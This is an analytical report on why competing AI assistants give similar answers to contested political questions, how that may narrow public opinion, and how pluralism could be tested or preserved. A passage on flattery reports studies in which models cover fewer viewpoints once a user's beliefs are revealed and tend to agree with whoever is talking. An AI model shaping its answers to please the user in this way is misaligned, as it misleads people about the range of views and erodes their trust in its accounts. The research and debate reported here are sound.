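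American developers also borrow from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American company, used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune its Inkling model, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. If Kimi had picked up habits from Claude or GPT, Inkling could have inherited them from Kimi. An engineer quoted in the article says that distillation is only a small part of training.

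None of these cases shows OpenAI, Anthropic or Google distilling one another's models, so deliberate distillation is a poor explanation for the similarity between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the three assistants the woman consulted.

Separately built assistants could still learn from one another by accident, through AI-generated text on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examined more than 5 million pages and found that hardly any contained such text before 2022, but almost a quarter did by August 2026. However, a page with some AI text may be mostly human writing, and AI text was least common on the pages most central to the web's link network. A developer that favours well-connected pages would therefore collect less of it. Nobody has measured how much AI text on the web contributes to similarity between assistants.

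### Shared judges, contractors and leaderboards

A company can also use a rival's model to judge its own model's answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning by having it grade answers against set criteria. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, used Claude to score and filter training data, and Xiaomi used it to judge answer quality. The practice may be common. TechRound quotes Musk as saying, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI."

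A teacher model can pass on a disposition through scores alone. In another of Tang and Yen's experiments, the students wrote their own answers and the teachers only scored them. Granite avoided harm 42.5% of the time with the cautious teacher's scores and 33.4% with the other's. The scores were based on the probability the teacher assigned to the student's text, which carries more information than a single mark out of ten, so ordinary grading may pass on less. But Goel and colleagues found that models give higher marks to models resembling themselves, which suggests that ordinary marks also move students towards the judge's answers. If several companies used Claude as a judge, their models could all drift towards the answers Claude would give.

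Much less evidence exists about the people who write and rate training examples. The leading developers do not name their suppliers, so the claim that shared contractors make assistants alike is only an inference. It is a reasonable one, because the same staff could bring the same ideas of a good answer to two clients' jobs even if the instructions differed. Fortier and colleagues' experiment suggests that a small overlap might be enough in some cases, because a single example could strengthen a tendency the model already had. A contractor's unusual ideas would have less influence, because such ideas needed several repetitions in the experiment.

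Developers compete on the same public leaderboards. Arena, for instance, ranks models by the votes of people who compare two answers. The Information reports that Kimi K3 came top of one of Arena's coding leaderboards, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. A ranking based on votes is another average of people's tastes, so developers that trained their models to climb it would all be training toward the same average. This competition is well documented, but its effect on how assistants answer contested questions is not. Training a model to rank higher at coding probably has little effect on how it describes compulsory voting.

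### Neutrality tests as a common target

If several developers trained their models to do well on the same neutrality test, the models might all learn the same form of balance. Some of the conditions for this exist. Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions for its neutrality test for others to use, and the US executive order applies the same two principles to every company that sells language models to federal agencies. But there is no public evidence that any of Anthropic's competitors trains on its test, or that the order has made their models' answers more alike.

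The effect would depend on what the test rewards. Suppose an answer about childcare proposes free nurseries, longer parental leave and a tax cut. It contains two left-wing ideas and one right-wing idea, so a grader that rewards equal space for left and right might mark it down. The model could restore the balance by adding looser staffing rules or by dropping parental leave. Both would earn the same mark, but dropping an idea is easier, so training might well teach the model to do that. If this happened at every company, all the assistants would present one idea from each side.

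Which two ideas survived would depend on what each model already tended to mention, not on the test. Models share habits from pretraining, so they would probably keep the same two. A common neutrality test might therefore narrow the range of views only a little if the models started out with different habits, but much more if they started out alike.

Neutrality tests cannot explain the similarity that researchers found in older models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were already giving similar answers before OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests in autumn 2025. The leading models also did not share one form of balance by then. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 had almost the same score for even-handedness, but Claude acknowledged opposing views more often. In the Swedish study, GPT usually wrote neutral texts and Grok seldom did.

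Federal purchasing has probably had a weak effect so far. The guidance calls for documents and a way to report bad answers, and a vendor can supply both without changing its model. The effect would be stronger if agencies required a minimum score on a particular test.

### Telling the causes apart

Outsiders cannot yet say how much each cause contributes, because companies don't disclose their exact mixture of training text, their raters' judgments or their choice of judges, and because the causes interact. For example, post-training can strengthen a habit from pretraining, which can then spread to other companies' models through distillation or the web.

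An experiment could separate these possible causes of convergence. Researchers would train 16 models from scratch, one for every combination of two pretraining datasets, two groups of raters, two distillation teachers and two neutrality graders. They would then ask all 16 the same contested questions and record which positions each one mentioned.

The 16 models form 120 pairs. In 8 pairs, the models share none of the four ingredients, and in another 8 they share only the pretraining text. If models in the second set of pairs mentioned more of the same positions than those in the first, the difference would be the effect of shared text alone. The same comparison works for raters, teachers and graders. Pairs that share two ingredients would show whether the causes reinforce each other.

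Pretraining is by far the most expensive step in this design. Pretraining only two base models and giving each one eight kinds of post-training would be cheaper, but then any two models that shared pretraining text would also share a base model, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not share one. Using small models would also cut the cost, but the results might be misleading. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's study of highlighted sentences, the smallest models agreed with each other no more than human readers did, so small models might show too little similarity to divide among the causes.

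Competing developers could get part of the answer at much lower cost by using copies they already have of their models from different stages of training. They could put the same questions to those copies and compare the answers without revealing any training data. This would show them when their assistants become alike, but they would still have to work out why.

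## Whether similar answers narrow what people think

If AI assistants all give similar answers about a topic such as compulsory voting, this can narrow public opinion only if many people read the answers, the answers change what those people think or write, and the changes bring people closer together. Researchers have some evidence on each point, but most of the experiments tested one company's assistant at a time.

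### Who asks, and how many assistants they use

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults. About half use chatbots and four in ten use them to look for information, but only 13% use them for news. Six in ten read the AI summaries that appear above search results, so AI-written answers also reach people who don't use chatbots.

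Worldwide, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and 1% of people call AI their main source of news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). A third of those who get news from chatbots ask them whether a news source is reliable. If assistants give similar answers about which outlets to trust, they could also affect what people read elsewhere.

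*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorted 248,935 political messages from users by purpose and found that nearly 65% asked for information or an explanation and 13% for help with writing. Some American voters asked chatbots to research their ballots and help them choose candidates in the 2026 midterms, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), but elections and voting accounted for only 4.8% of the political conversations in one large collection. Assistants therefore have more chances to influence opinion by choosing which facts and arguments to include in an explanation than by recommending a party.

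Many people use more than one assistant. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), the shares of adults who use each of seven chatbots add up to 116%. Since only about half of adults use any, the average user has used more than two. Awan, Munaf and Noor found in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) that 82% of 170 active users had used at least two, but they recruited mainly through online technology forums, where people like to try new tools.

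People can use two assistants without comparing their answers. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American users in which four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different ones for different tasks. Someone who writes code with Claude and asks ChatGPT about politics still gets only one assistant's answer about politics.

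ChatGPT is the main assistant for 58% of the users in Zou's survey, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. With these shares, the effective number of assistants is about 2.4. If everyone asked only their main assistant, and each assistant argued for a different position, the effective number of positions would also be about 2.4. Any similarity between the assistants' positions would lower that number.

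### Whether an assistant changes minds

An assistant with a built-in slant can shift its users' opinions. Sourati and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues had people write social media posts with help from a model set up to be either positive or negative about the subject. The writers adopted the model's slant in their posts, and their answers to a later survey moved in the same direction. Because the model was deliberately opinionated, the experiment provides little evidence about assistants whose developers train them to be balanced.

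*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested ordinary assistants from six developers: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. The study used 65 policy proposals on subjects such as voting rules, energy, taxes and AI chatbots. Each of 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to a randomly assigned assistant, and then rated them again. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel.

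The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had one said it changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the questions about American politics and 1.30 points on those about chatbots. Some of this movement is noise, because people often give different numbers when they rate the same proposal twice. The assistants still shifted views significantly compared with the control group, but less than in earlier research where experimenters told models to persuade.

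Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the six models' effects on the opinions of people who talked to them. The effects did differ on one of the 12 topics, targets for American emissions, but with that many tests a single such result could easily be chance.

This is the most direct evidence that similar answers from competing developers have similar effects on people, but it is not very strong. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. It also did not cover immigration or gender, the topics on which Grok differed most from the other models in the Swedish election study.

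### Moving opinions without narrowing them

Assistants can shift everyone's opinions without making them more alike. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If a conversation adds one point to each rating, the ratings become 3, 6 and 9, and the people disagree as much as before. If instead each person moves a fifth of the way towards 6, the ratings become 2.8, 5.2 and 7.6, and the gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from 6 points to 4.8.

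Hewitt and colleagues checked whether people's views converged by comparing the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of their spread around the average, before and after the conversations. It rose by 0.11 on the questions about American politics and by 0.10 on those about chatbots. The increase was not significantly larger than in the control group, so the conversations may not have caused it, but they clearly did not make people's views more alike.

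This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that everyone who talks to similar assistants drifts towards the same opinion. But the researchers supplied the proposals, so the ratings don't measure which other options people thought of. If all six assistants failed to mention a tax credit for people who vote, fewer people could think of it even as ratings of a plan to fine non-voters spread out. To detect that narrowing, researchers would have to ask people after the conversation which options and arguments come to mind, and compare their answers.

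### When agreement is a gain

Variety of opinion isn't always worth keeping. Suppose half of a town believes that compulsory voting lowers turnout, and AI assistants persuade them with good evidence that it raises turnout. The range of beliefs in the town shrinks, but people are better informed. People who agree about turnout can also have a more useful argument about whether it's fair to fine people for not voting. It's better still if all the assistants give the same evidence, because then nobody's grasp of the facts depends on which company's product they use.

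Hewitt and colleagues extend this argument from facts to opinions. They compare assistants with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and answers the same survey before and after. People who disagree about policy can still accept this as a fair way to change people's minds. If conversations with assistants move opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls do, that is some reason to think the assistants' influence is good.

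The researchers took their 65 proposals from four such polls held between 2019 and 2023. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with assistants, whether the proposals were about American politics or chatbots. The control group showed no such pattern. So when six assistants push people in the same direction, it may be because they all present the considerations that an informed discussion would bring out.

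This is a serious argument with better data behind it than most of the warnings have, but it has two weaknesses. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that assistants may change people's minds by quite different means from a deliberative poll, even when the results match. And, for the same reason as before, assistants could move opinion on the listed proposals in the same direction as a poll and still all omit the same things.

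Conversations with assistants did not reduce polarization in this experiment. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. After the conversations with assistants, it grew by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Perhaps people soften towards the other party when they meet its supporters, which doesn't happen in a private conversation with an assistant.

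### Writing with an assistant

The evidence of narrowing is stronger for what people write than for what they think. In *Language models and language change*, Trott reviews an experiment in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with suggestions from GPT-3 (an OpenAI base model), or with suggestions from InstructGPT (which OpenAI had post-trained with human feedback). Essays on the same topic were more alike when the writers had help from InstructGPT than when they had help from GPT-3 or none. The InstructGPT essays were also more likely than unaided essays to share five-word sequences. Both models are now very old, and they suggested ways to continue a text, whereas people today often ask an assistant for a whole draft.

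Sourati and colleagues describe two experiments on content. In one, when Indian participants wrote about subjects such as food with a model's help, their essays became more like those of Americans and lost details such as rituals. In the other, people who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas, and more elaborate ones, than people working alone, but their ideas varied less from person to person.

Sourati and colleagues use such results to argue that models can narrow language, perspective and reasoning. Models favour common phrases and viewpoints, people absorb these as they write, and the resulting text goes into the training data of later models, which favour them even more. The researchers fear that people will come to see the model's way of framing a problem, or its explicit step-by-step reasoning, as the correct one.

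Their evidence is stronger for language than for reasoning. For language, they cite measured declines in the variety of writing styles on Reddit and in scientific journals. For reasoning, they rely more on studies of how models behave and on short experiments with people, and they list the long-term effects on thinking as an open question because nobody has followed users for long enough. Two of the three wrote an opinion piece with Yalda Daryani that makes a similar case about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together. The opinion piece, which USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* summarises, reviews earlier studies and adds no experiment comparing the three assistants' effects on users.

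Participants in each of the writing experiments described here used the same model, or two models from the same company, so the results show what happens when everybody uses one assistant. People should converge less when they use different assistants, to a degree that depends on how similar those assistants are.

### A model of writers who adapt

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out mathematically when writers who share an assistant keep their own styles. They describe a style by how often a writer uses various features, such as particular words or sentence structures. Each time somebody writes with the assistant, their style changes according to this rule:

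new style = (1 − α) × old style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style]

Here α is how quickly the writer adapts, and λ is how much the writer conforms to the assistant, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose Anna likes to write 10% of her sentences in the first person, Ben likes 50%, and the assistant uses 20%. If λ is 0.5, Anna's target is halfway between 10% and 20%, or 15%, and Ben's is 35%, so the gap between them falls from 40 percentage points to 20. α affects only how long they take to reach these targets.

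In general, the assistant multiplies the gap between two writers by 1 − λ. Variety disappears completely only if all writers end up with the same target, for example because they have the same preferences or conform fully.

Thejaswi and colleagues then let the assistant learn from what its users write. If everybody shares one assistant and conforms to the same degree, this changes the style that people gather around, but leaves the gaps between them the same size. If each writer has a personalised assistant, the gap is multiplied by

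(1 − λ) ÷ (1 − ρλ)

where ρ is the share of the assistant's new training that comes from that writer's own text and not from everyone's. For Anna and Ben, with λ still at 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Assistant | Final gap between Anna and Ben |
|---|---|
| None | 40 points |
| Shared, never updated | 20 points |
| Shared, learns from all its users | 20 points |
| Personalised, ρ = 2/3 | 30 points |
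| Personalised, ρ = 1 | 40 points |

In simulations with 100 writers, final variety was three times as high with fully personalised assistants (0.171) as with assistants that learned only from the whole population (0.057).

The second and third rows seem to contradict Sourati and colleagues, who expect the loop between writers and models to keep reducing variety. They disagree because the mathematical model assumes that Anna will keep preferring 10%, however long she uses the assistant, while Sourati and colleagues worry that people's preferences will change. If Anna's and Ben's preferences both drifted towards the assistant's style, the gap would keep shrinking. Only a long study of real writers could settle which view is closer to the truth.

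Thejaswi and colleagues do not model competing developers, but their rule can be applied to that case. If Ben switched to an assistant that writes 40% of its sentences in the first person, his target would rise to 45%, and the gap between him and Anna would be 30 points instead of 20. If Anna used the 40% assistant and Ben used the 20% one, the gap would be only 10 points, so different assistants don't guarantee more variety between any two people. If Ben's new assistant also used 20%, switching would not change his target or the gap.

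The model also explains why people might conform more than is good for the group. Familiar prose is easier to read and reviewers may reward it, so each writer has a reason to move towards the assistant's style. A writer who does so loses some of their own voice and also makes other writers less distinctive. The writer feels only the first loss. Suppose everyone gives a weight of 3 to being easy to read, 1 to keeping their own style and 1 to standing out from others. Writers who look after their own interests will then choose a λ of 2/3, but the group would be better off at 1/2, where the variety of styles (measured by squared distances) would be 2.25 times as great.

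If nobody cares about standing out, the two values of λ are equal and the convergence does no harm. Thejaswi and colleagues call this "beneficial standardization", and technical manuals are a good example. The analysis concerns style and is based on assumed preferences, not observations of writers. Opinions may behave differently, because a person can keep a view while adopting someone else's way of expressing it.

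### When wording converges but ideas do not

Gordon Burtch looked for that difference in computer code, where wording is easier to separate from ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* covers 61,565 programs that people entered in 285 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so differences between their programs reflect different choices.

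Programs that use random numbers often start from an arbitrary number called a "seed", and many programmers pick 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about 42% of the programs that set a seed used 42. That share had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month. It then rose by about 1.2 points a month, reaching 92% in May 2026.

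Burtch compared whole programs using two measures. The first responds to the literal text, and the second, an embedding designed for code, responds to what a program does. The average distance between programs in the same contest began to fall on the first measure after ChatGPT's release, and had fallen roughly 9% by mid-2026. Burtch found no significant change on the second measure. The results were similar for people who had been competing since before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners does not explain them.

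The finding about ideas is less certain than the one about wording. Burtch's margin of error for the average distance in approach is wide enough to include a monthly fall as large as the one in wording. Contests with more signs of AI use also had somewhat more similar approaches, though the link was weaker than for wording. Firmer support for the finding comes from a count of the independent ways in which a contest's programs differ in approach, which did not fall after ChatGPT's release and may have risen slightly.

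The study does not record which assistants the contestants used. They presumably used several companies' products, which makes the study closer to real life than the writing experiments. But it cannot show whether switching to another company's assistant would have made a contestant's code more distinctive.

Contestants' programs became more alike in variable names, data handling and plotting, but not in their calls to machine-learning algorithms. Burtch thinks this is because people converge on whatever they leave to the assistant. A contestant who cares about winning chooses the algorithm and lets the assistant name the variables and load the data. Kaggle also rewards people for finding something their competitors missed. Burtch expects more convergence in ideas where people lack that incentive, or where they trust the assistant to choose the approach.

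Questions about politics often meet both conditions. The undecided woman who asks for the arguments for and against compulsory voting lets the assistant choose them and, like the parent in the childcare example, has little reason to look for unusual ones. Someone who already opposes compulsory voting and asks for help with a letter, by contrast, leaves only the wording to the assistant. Requests for information or explanation, like the woman's, are the most common kind of political message, so if Burtch is right, the ideas people get from assistants are more likely to converge in politics than in a programming contest.

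## Ways to preserve a range of views across all assistants

An assistant asked about compulsory voting could easily present different arguments from the ones it chooses. Its developer could broaden the answer, the user could ask for a particular perspective, or competing companies could let their assistants differ openly. Finding out whether any of these measures is necessary, or has worked, requires examining the assistants together.

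### Testing the assistants as a set

A set-level test is one whose score depends on the answers of several developers' assistants at once. It could work like this:

1. Choose the questions and list the positions on each that an informed person could defend. The list should come from people, for example from surveys, parliamentary debates and campaign groups.
2. Put each question to every widely used assistant, in several wordings and many times over, through the public apps with their normal settings.
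3. Record how much space each answer gives to each position, and which positions it omits.
4. Weight each assistant by how many people use it for questions of this kind.
5. Calculate the effective number of positions and compare it with a baseline chosen in advance.

Suppose three assistants answer a question about compulsory voting, and the list has four positions: the state could fine non-voters, leave voting optional, reward people who vote, or make voting compulsory but add "none of the above" to the ballot.

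| Assistant | Share of use | Fines | Free choice | Rewards | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 30% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Third | 10% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| All, weighted by use | 100% | 48% | 45% | 5% | 2% |

The squared shares in the bottom row add up to 0.436, so the effective number of positions is 2.3. Counting the three assistants equally would give 2.8, which is too high because few people use the third.

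A score of 2.3 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 200 people with varied opinions answered the same question and gave the four positions 35%, 35%, 20% and 10% of the space, their score would be 3.4. The first assistant alone scores 2, so its two competitors raise the score for what the public hears by only 0.3.

Coding the answers is the hardest step. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) avoids fixing the categories by hand. The researchers sorted the sentences of book reviews into themes, then grouped the reviews by the themes they combined. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), they also compared the models' output with an equally large held-back set of human reviews. This is a good baseline, because even a second group of people would not cover everything the first group said.

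Using a language model as the coder is cheaper but risky. *PERSPECTRA* reports that leading models overestimated the number of distinct viewpoints in a set of arguments and misread passages that concede a point to the other side. A coder with these faults would make the assistants look more varied than they are, so people should check a sample of its work.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing so far to a test of a whole set of assistants. It studied eight models from five developers. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the national population in age, sex, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions in their own words, rated how well each model's answer represented their view, and voted on other people's statements. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views. An answer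 counted as covering a viewpoint if the group that held it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

The average model covered 39% of the viewpoints, and the eight models together covered 69%, so consulting all eight would have helped a good deal. But all eight missed the other 31%, about 16 times the roughly 2% they would all have missed if their omissions had been independent and every viewpoint equally easy to cover.

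This probably overestimates how much the models' blind spots overlap. Some viewpoints are harder to represent than others, and some people may give everything a low rating. On the political questions, a person's average rating of seven answers predicted their rating of the eighth fairly well (correlation 0.64). Similar answers would produce that result, but so would differences in how strictly people rate. The groups are also rough, since about 60 people answered each question and some "viewpoints" were held by only one person. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted viewpoints by the number of people who held them, the eight models together covered 77%.

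A university or a media regulator could run a full test, since anyone can buy access to the assistants. With five assistants, 100 questions, ten wordings and 20 repetitions, the test would need 100,000 answers, which is cheap compared with training a model. But outsiders lack the data to weight the results. Zou's survey found that ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, but it doesn't show how many of them ask it about politics. Outsiders also can't see how people word their questions or how stored memories change the answers. Developers have this information and could give an independent body the totals without handing over any conversations.

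It would also be hard to hold any one company responsible for a bad result, because each could reply that its own answers were balanced. To address this, the tester could recalculate the score without each assistant in turn. In the example, removing the first assistant raises the effective number to 2.8, and removing the third lowers it to 2.1, even though the third has only a tenth of the users. Publishing these figures would give the third company some credit for being different. It would also tempt companies to add silly positions to raise their scores, so somebody would still have to judge which positions belong on the list.

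### Making each answer broader

If every assistant gave all the reasonable answers to a question in one response, it would not matter that the assistants were alike. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this approach "Overton pluralism", after the Overton window, the range of views people consider acceptable in public debate.

The eight models in Poole-Dayan's study were far from this, with scores from 35% to 42%. Only Google's Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average. The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. Seven of the models covered none of them, and OpenAI's o4-mini covered two, including the most popular, that stricter laws would reduce violence.

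The models could have received these scores without leaving out most viewpoints, because someone whose view got a single sentence might well rate the answer a 3, which counts as a failure. The researchers also suggest that large groups are hard to satisfy because their members disagree about whether an answer represents them. That may be why seven of the eight models scored below a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group.

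For seven of the models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage of viewpoints on 15 political questions with an earlier study's ratings of political slant. The models that people saw as more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (correlation −0.41). With only seven models, this could easily be chance, so it is poor evidence of a trade-off, but it is enough to show that a good neutrality score does not guarantee good coverage.

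The ranking of models depends heavily on which questions they are asked. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on those about family, work and religion, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the others. A developer that reported only one overall figure would hide this.

To make testing cheaper, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions. When they replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with predictions, the ranking of the eight models hardly changed (the average correlation was 0.88). But Gemini's predictions moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first, and ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. The scores for three later models (35% for Grok 4, 33% for GPT-5.1 and 19% for Gemini 3 Pro) are based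 only on these predictions.

Developers can directly train models to present a wider range of views, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The researchers tested their models on the same 60 questions but rewrote the judge's instructions to suit answers with several perspectives, so their scores are not comparable with the original ones.

Ordinary post-training may already preserve some of the range of views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* finds that post-trained models give longer answers, each of which combines material from several of the base model's answers. On this account, much of the apparent loss of variety between answers occurs because each answer now contains more of that variety, and because post-training removes irrelevant and unhelpful text. This would suit someone who wants an explanation, provided that the combined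 answers still include unusual positions.

Breadth costs the reader time. Poole-Dayan's method found 19 viewpoints on the firing of government workers, and nobody wants to read an answer that covers them all. A model can also raise its coverage by including views that hardly anybody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with a second measure:

coverage = supported views in the answer ÷ all supported views

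validity = supported views in the answer ÷ all views in the answer

If people support five views and an answer presents four of them plus four that nobody supports, its coverage is 80% but its validity is only 50%. Both figures depend on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible. If all developers used the same list of views, their assistants would all miss the views left off that list.

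For many tasks, a model can give only one answer, however broad its knowledge. Jain and colleagues propose a method that could help, in which the model first identifies the kind of task, then writes several answers that differ in the way that matters for it, such as the viewpoint in a piece of advice or the plot in a story. The model can then return one of them. When the task was to write a metaphor about time, the answers covered 1.6 to 3.5 times as much of a map of meanings as those from ordinary sampling. The method does not change answers to factual questions.

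Choosing among the answers at random makes sense when a user asks for a metaphor, but a parent who wants a letter to a politician would probably prefer to see a one-line summary of each of the four childcare reforms and pick one. An assistant acting for her without supervision cannot ask each time, though it could follow preferences she has already stated.

### Letting users set the perspective

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* calls a model "steerable" if it can faithfully take on a perspective that someone specifies. A user could ask for a libertarian's view of compulsory voting and then a trade unionist's. A church or a union could also write its own guidance for an assistant that its members use. Researchers have built versions of this, including a system with separate modules for different communities and another that drew its rules from members of the public. But Poole-Dayan and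 colleagues note that hardly anyone has tested whether such methods represent people's views better.

Letting users choose which positions an assistant presents requires little extra work, because assistants already argue for most positions on request. It also respects people's choices. How much it widens the range of views across all assistants depends on how many people use it. If an assistant normally presents two positions equally, and 10% of users choose a setting that presents one of two others, the effective number of positions rises only from 2 to 2.4. People are also unlikely to ask for a position they have never heard of.

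Flattery is a more serious problem. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) split comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads into separate claims and checked how many of them models covered. The models covered fewer when the prompt revealed what the user believed. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, so the exact figures may not carry over to other groups. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because a user who describes their outlook to get a more useful answer may get a narrower one.

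Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that assistants fail mainly by agreeing with whoever is talking to them, rather than by covering too few views. Poole-Dayan's results suggest that both problems are real. The models in that study wrote one answer per question for everybody, so they had no individual to flatter, yet their coverage still fell well short.

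Even without flattery, people might choose the perspective they already hold and never compare it with another. Developers could reduce this risk by making the perspective setting visible and easy to change, and by having the assistant add the best objection to the view it has just presented. OpenAI has made a sensible start with its rule that a model may adopt a viewpoint on request but not because it has guessed the user's politics.

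Some perspectives should not be available at all. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, proposes three levels of cultural adaptation. An assistant can freely adapt its language, formality and examples to a culture. It can also adapt its recommendations where societies reasonably weigh things differently, and here *Position* recommends presenting the range of reasonable views. But it should not treat bribery as acceptable because bribery is common somewhere, or reproduce misogyny as often as it occurs in a population. *Position* acknowledges that people will dispute where the boundaries fall.

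### Balance within outlets or variety between them

Governments have faced a similar choice with the media. Under "internal pluralism", each outlet has to carry a range of views. Under "external pluralism", the range comes from many outlets with different outlooks.

Britain's broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, requires licensed broadcasters to treat politics with "due impartiality" and to include a wide range of significant views on major controversies. Newspapers have no such duty, and several openly back a party at elections. The word "due" lets a broadcaster give less weight to a view with little support or evidence. Broadcasters have not always used that freedom well. In 2018 the BBC had to remind its journalists that impartial coverage of climate change did not require including an outright denier.

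The United States moved from internal pluralism towards external pluralism. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views on them. The Federal Communications Commission dropped it after concluding that it discouraged stations from covering controversy, since airing one side created a duty to air the other. Opinionated talk radio then grew quickly, much of it conservative. People still argue about how much the repeal contributed, because music was moving to FM at the time and AM stations needed something else to broadcast.

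Other countries have supported variety between outlets. The Netherlands gave airtime to Catholic, Protestant, socialist and other broadcasting associations. Sweden began subsidising weaker newspapers in 1971 so that towns would keep more than one, which slowed closures but did not stop them. German law has long presumed that a private television group has too much power over opinion once its channels reach 30% of the audience.

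It is hard to say which system works better, because countries that chose differently also differ in their parties, languages and advertising markets. Internal pluralism gives people who use only one outlet a range of views, but outlets can all comply by staging the same two-sided debate. External pluralism lets small movements have their own outlets, but those outlets need money to survive, and people tend to choose outlets they already agree with.

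Neutrality rules for assistants resemble the British rules requiring broadcasters to be impartial, but British broadcasters operate alongside partisan newspapers, and there is no equivalent set of partisan assistants. People can still find other views in newspapers, in books and among their neighbours. But as they get more of their explanations from assistants, the case for some variety among assistants becomes stronger.

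Developers could preserve a range of views by giving their assistants openly different outlooks. Grok's positions in the Swedish election study show that this is possible. Users can allow for an assistant's slant if they know about it, as newspaper readers do. But people who use only one assistant would hear only one side. A declared outlook also conflicts with Anthropic's and OpenAI's defaults. It might fall under the US purchasing order's exception for judgments that users can readily see, but it would hardly meet the order's demand for a nonpartisan tool.

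Partisan assistants seem reasonable for small companies but bad for the largest. Variety between outlets is safe only if none of them dominates, and ChatGPT's 58% is nearly twice the threshold in the German rule. If ChatGPT adopted a party line, the effect on public opinion could far outweigh any gain in variety.

Assistants can also differ without taking sides. One might draw on history, another on foreign examples, and a third on proposals that no major party supports. Each could be even-handed, and the public would hear a wider range of ideas than if all three drew on the same material. This approach fits the existing neutrality rules much better than partisan assistants do, and it deserves more attention.

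### Training models to fail in different places

Such differences could come from training. In November 2026, Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold published *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a theory of when several models can avoid failing on the same case. It considers someone who wants to use one dataset to train *k* accurate models for *k* organisations, such as banks deciding on loans.

If k banks each train a model on their own independent data, and each model has probability q of misjudging a particular applicant, the probability that all of them misjudge her is q^k. The question is how close the banks can come to q^k with shared data.

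Whether retraining helps depends on the source of the mistakes. If the data contain nobody like the applicant, retraining is useless, as in the earlier example of the missing group. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed to reduce the chance of joint failure to γ grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ). Reducing that chance from 1% to 0.01% therefore doubles the minimum amount of data needed.

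If the mistakes come from random choices made during training, retraining can help. The proof uses methods that are "replicable", meaning that with the same random settings they would nearly always make the same prediction about the applicant even if they had trained on a different sample. Let ρ be the chance that they would not. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets,

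chance that all *k* models fail ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

With q at 10%, ρ at 1% and three models, the limit is 0.3³, or 2.7%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. Independent data would give 0.1%. Although the method is designed for consistency, it produces variety because its mistakes depend mainly on the random settings and hardly at all on the sample, so each new choice of settings is close to a fresh attempt.

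Replicable methods need a lot of data, so the researchers recommend dividing the data and training each model on a separate part, unless an organisation wants replicability for other reasons. They also cite an earlier result that, for a fixed amount of data, two models trained on separate halves have a better guarantee against joint failure than one model trained on all the data and used twice. This result holds if some rule of the type being learned fits the data perfectly.

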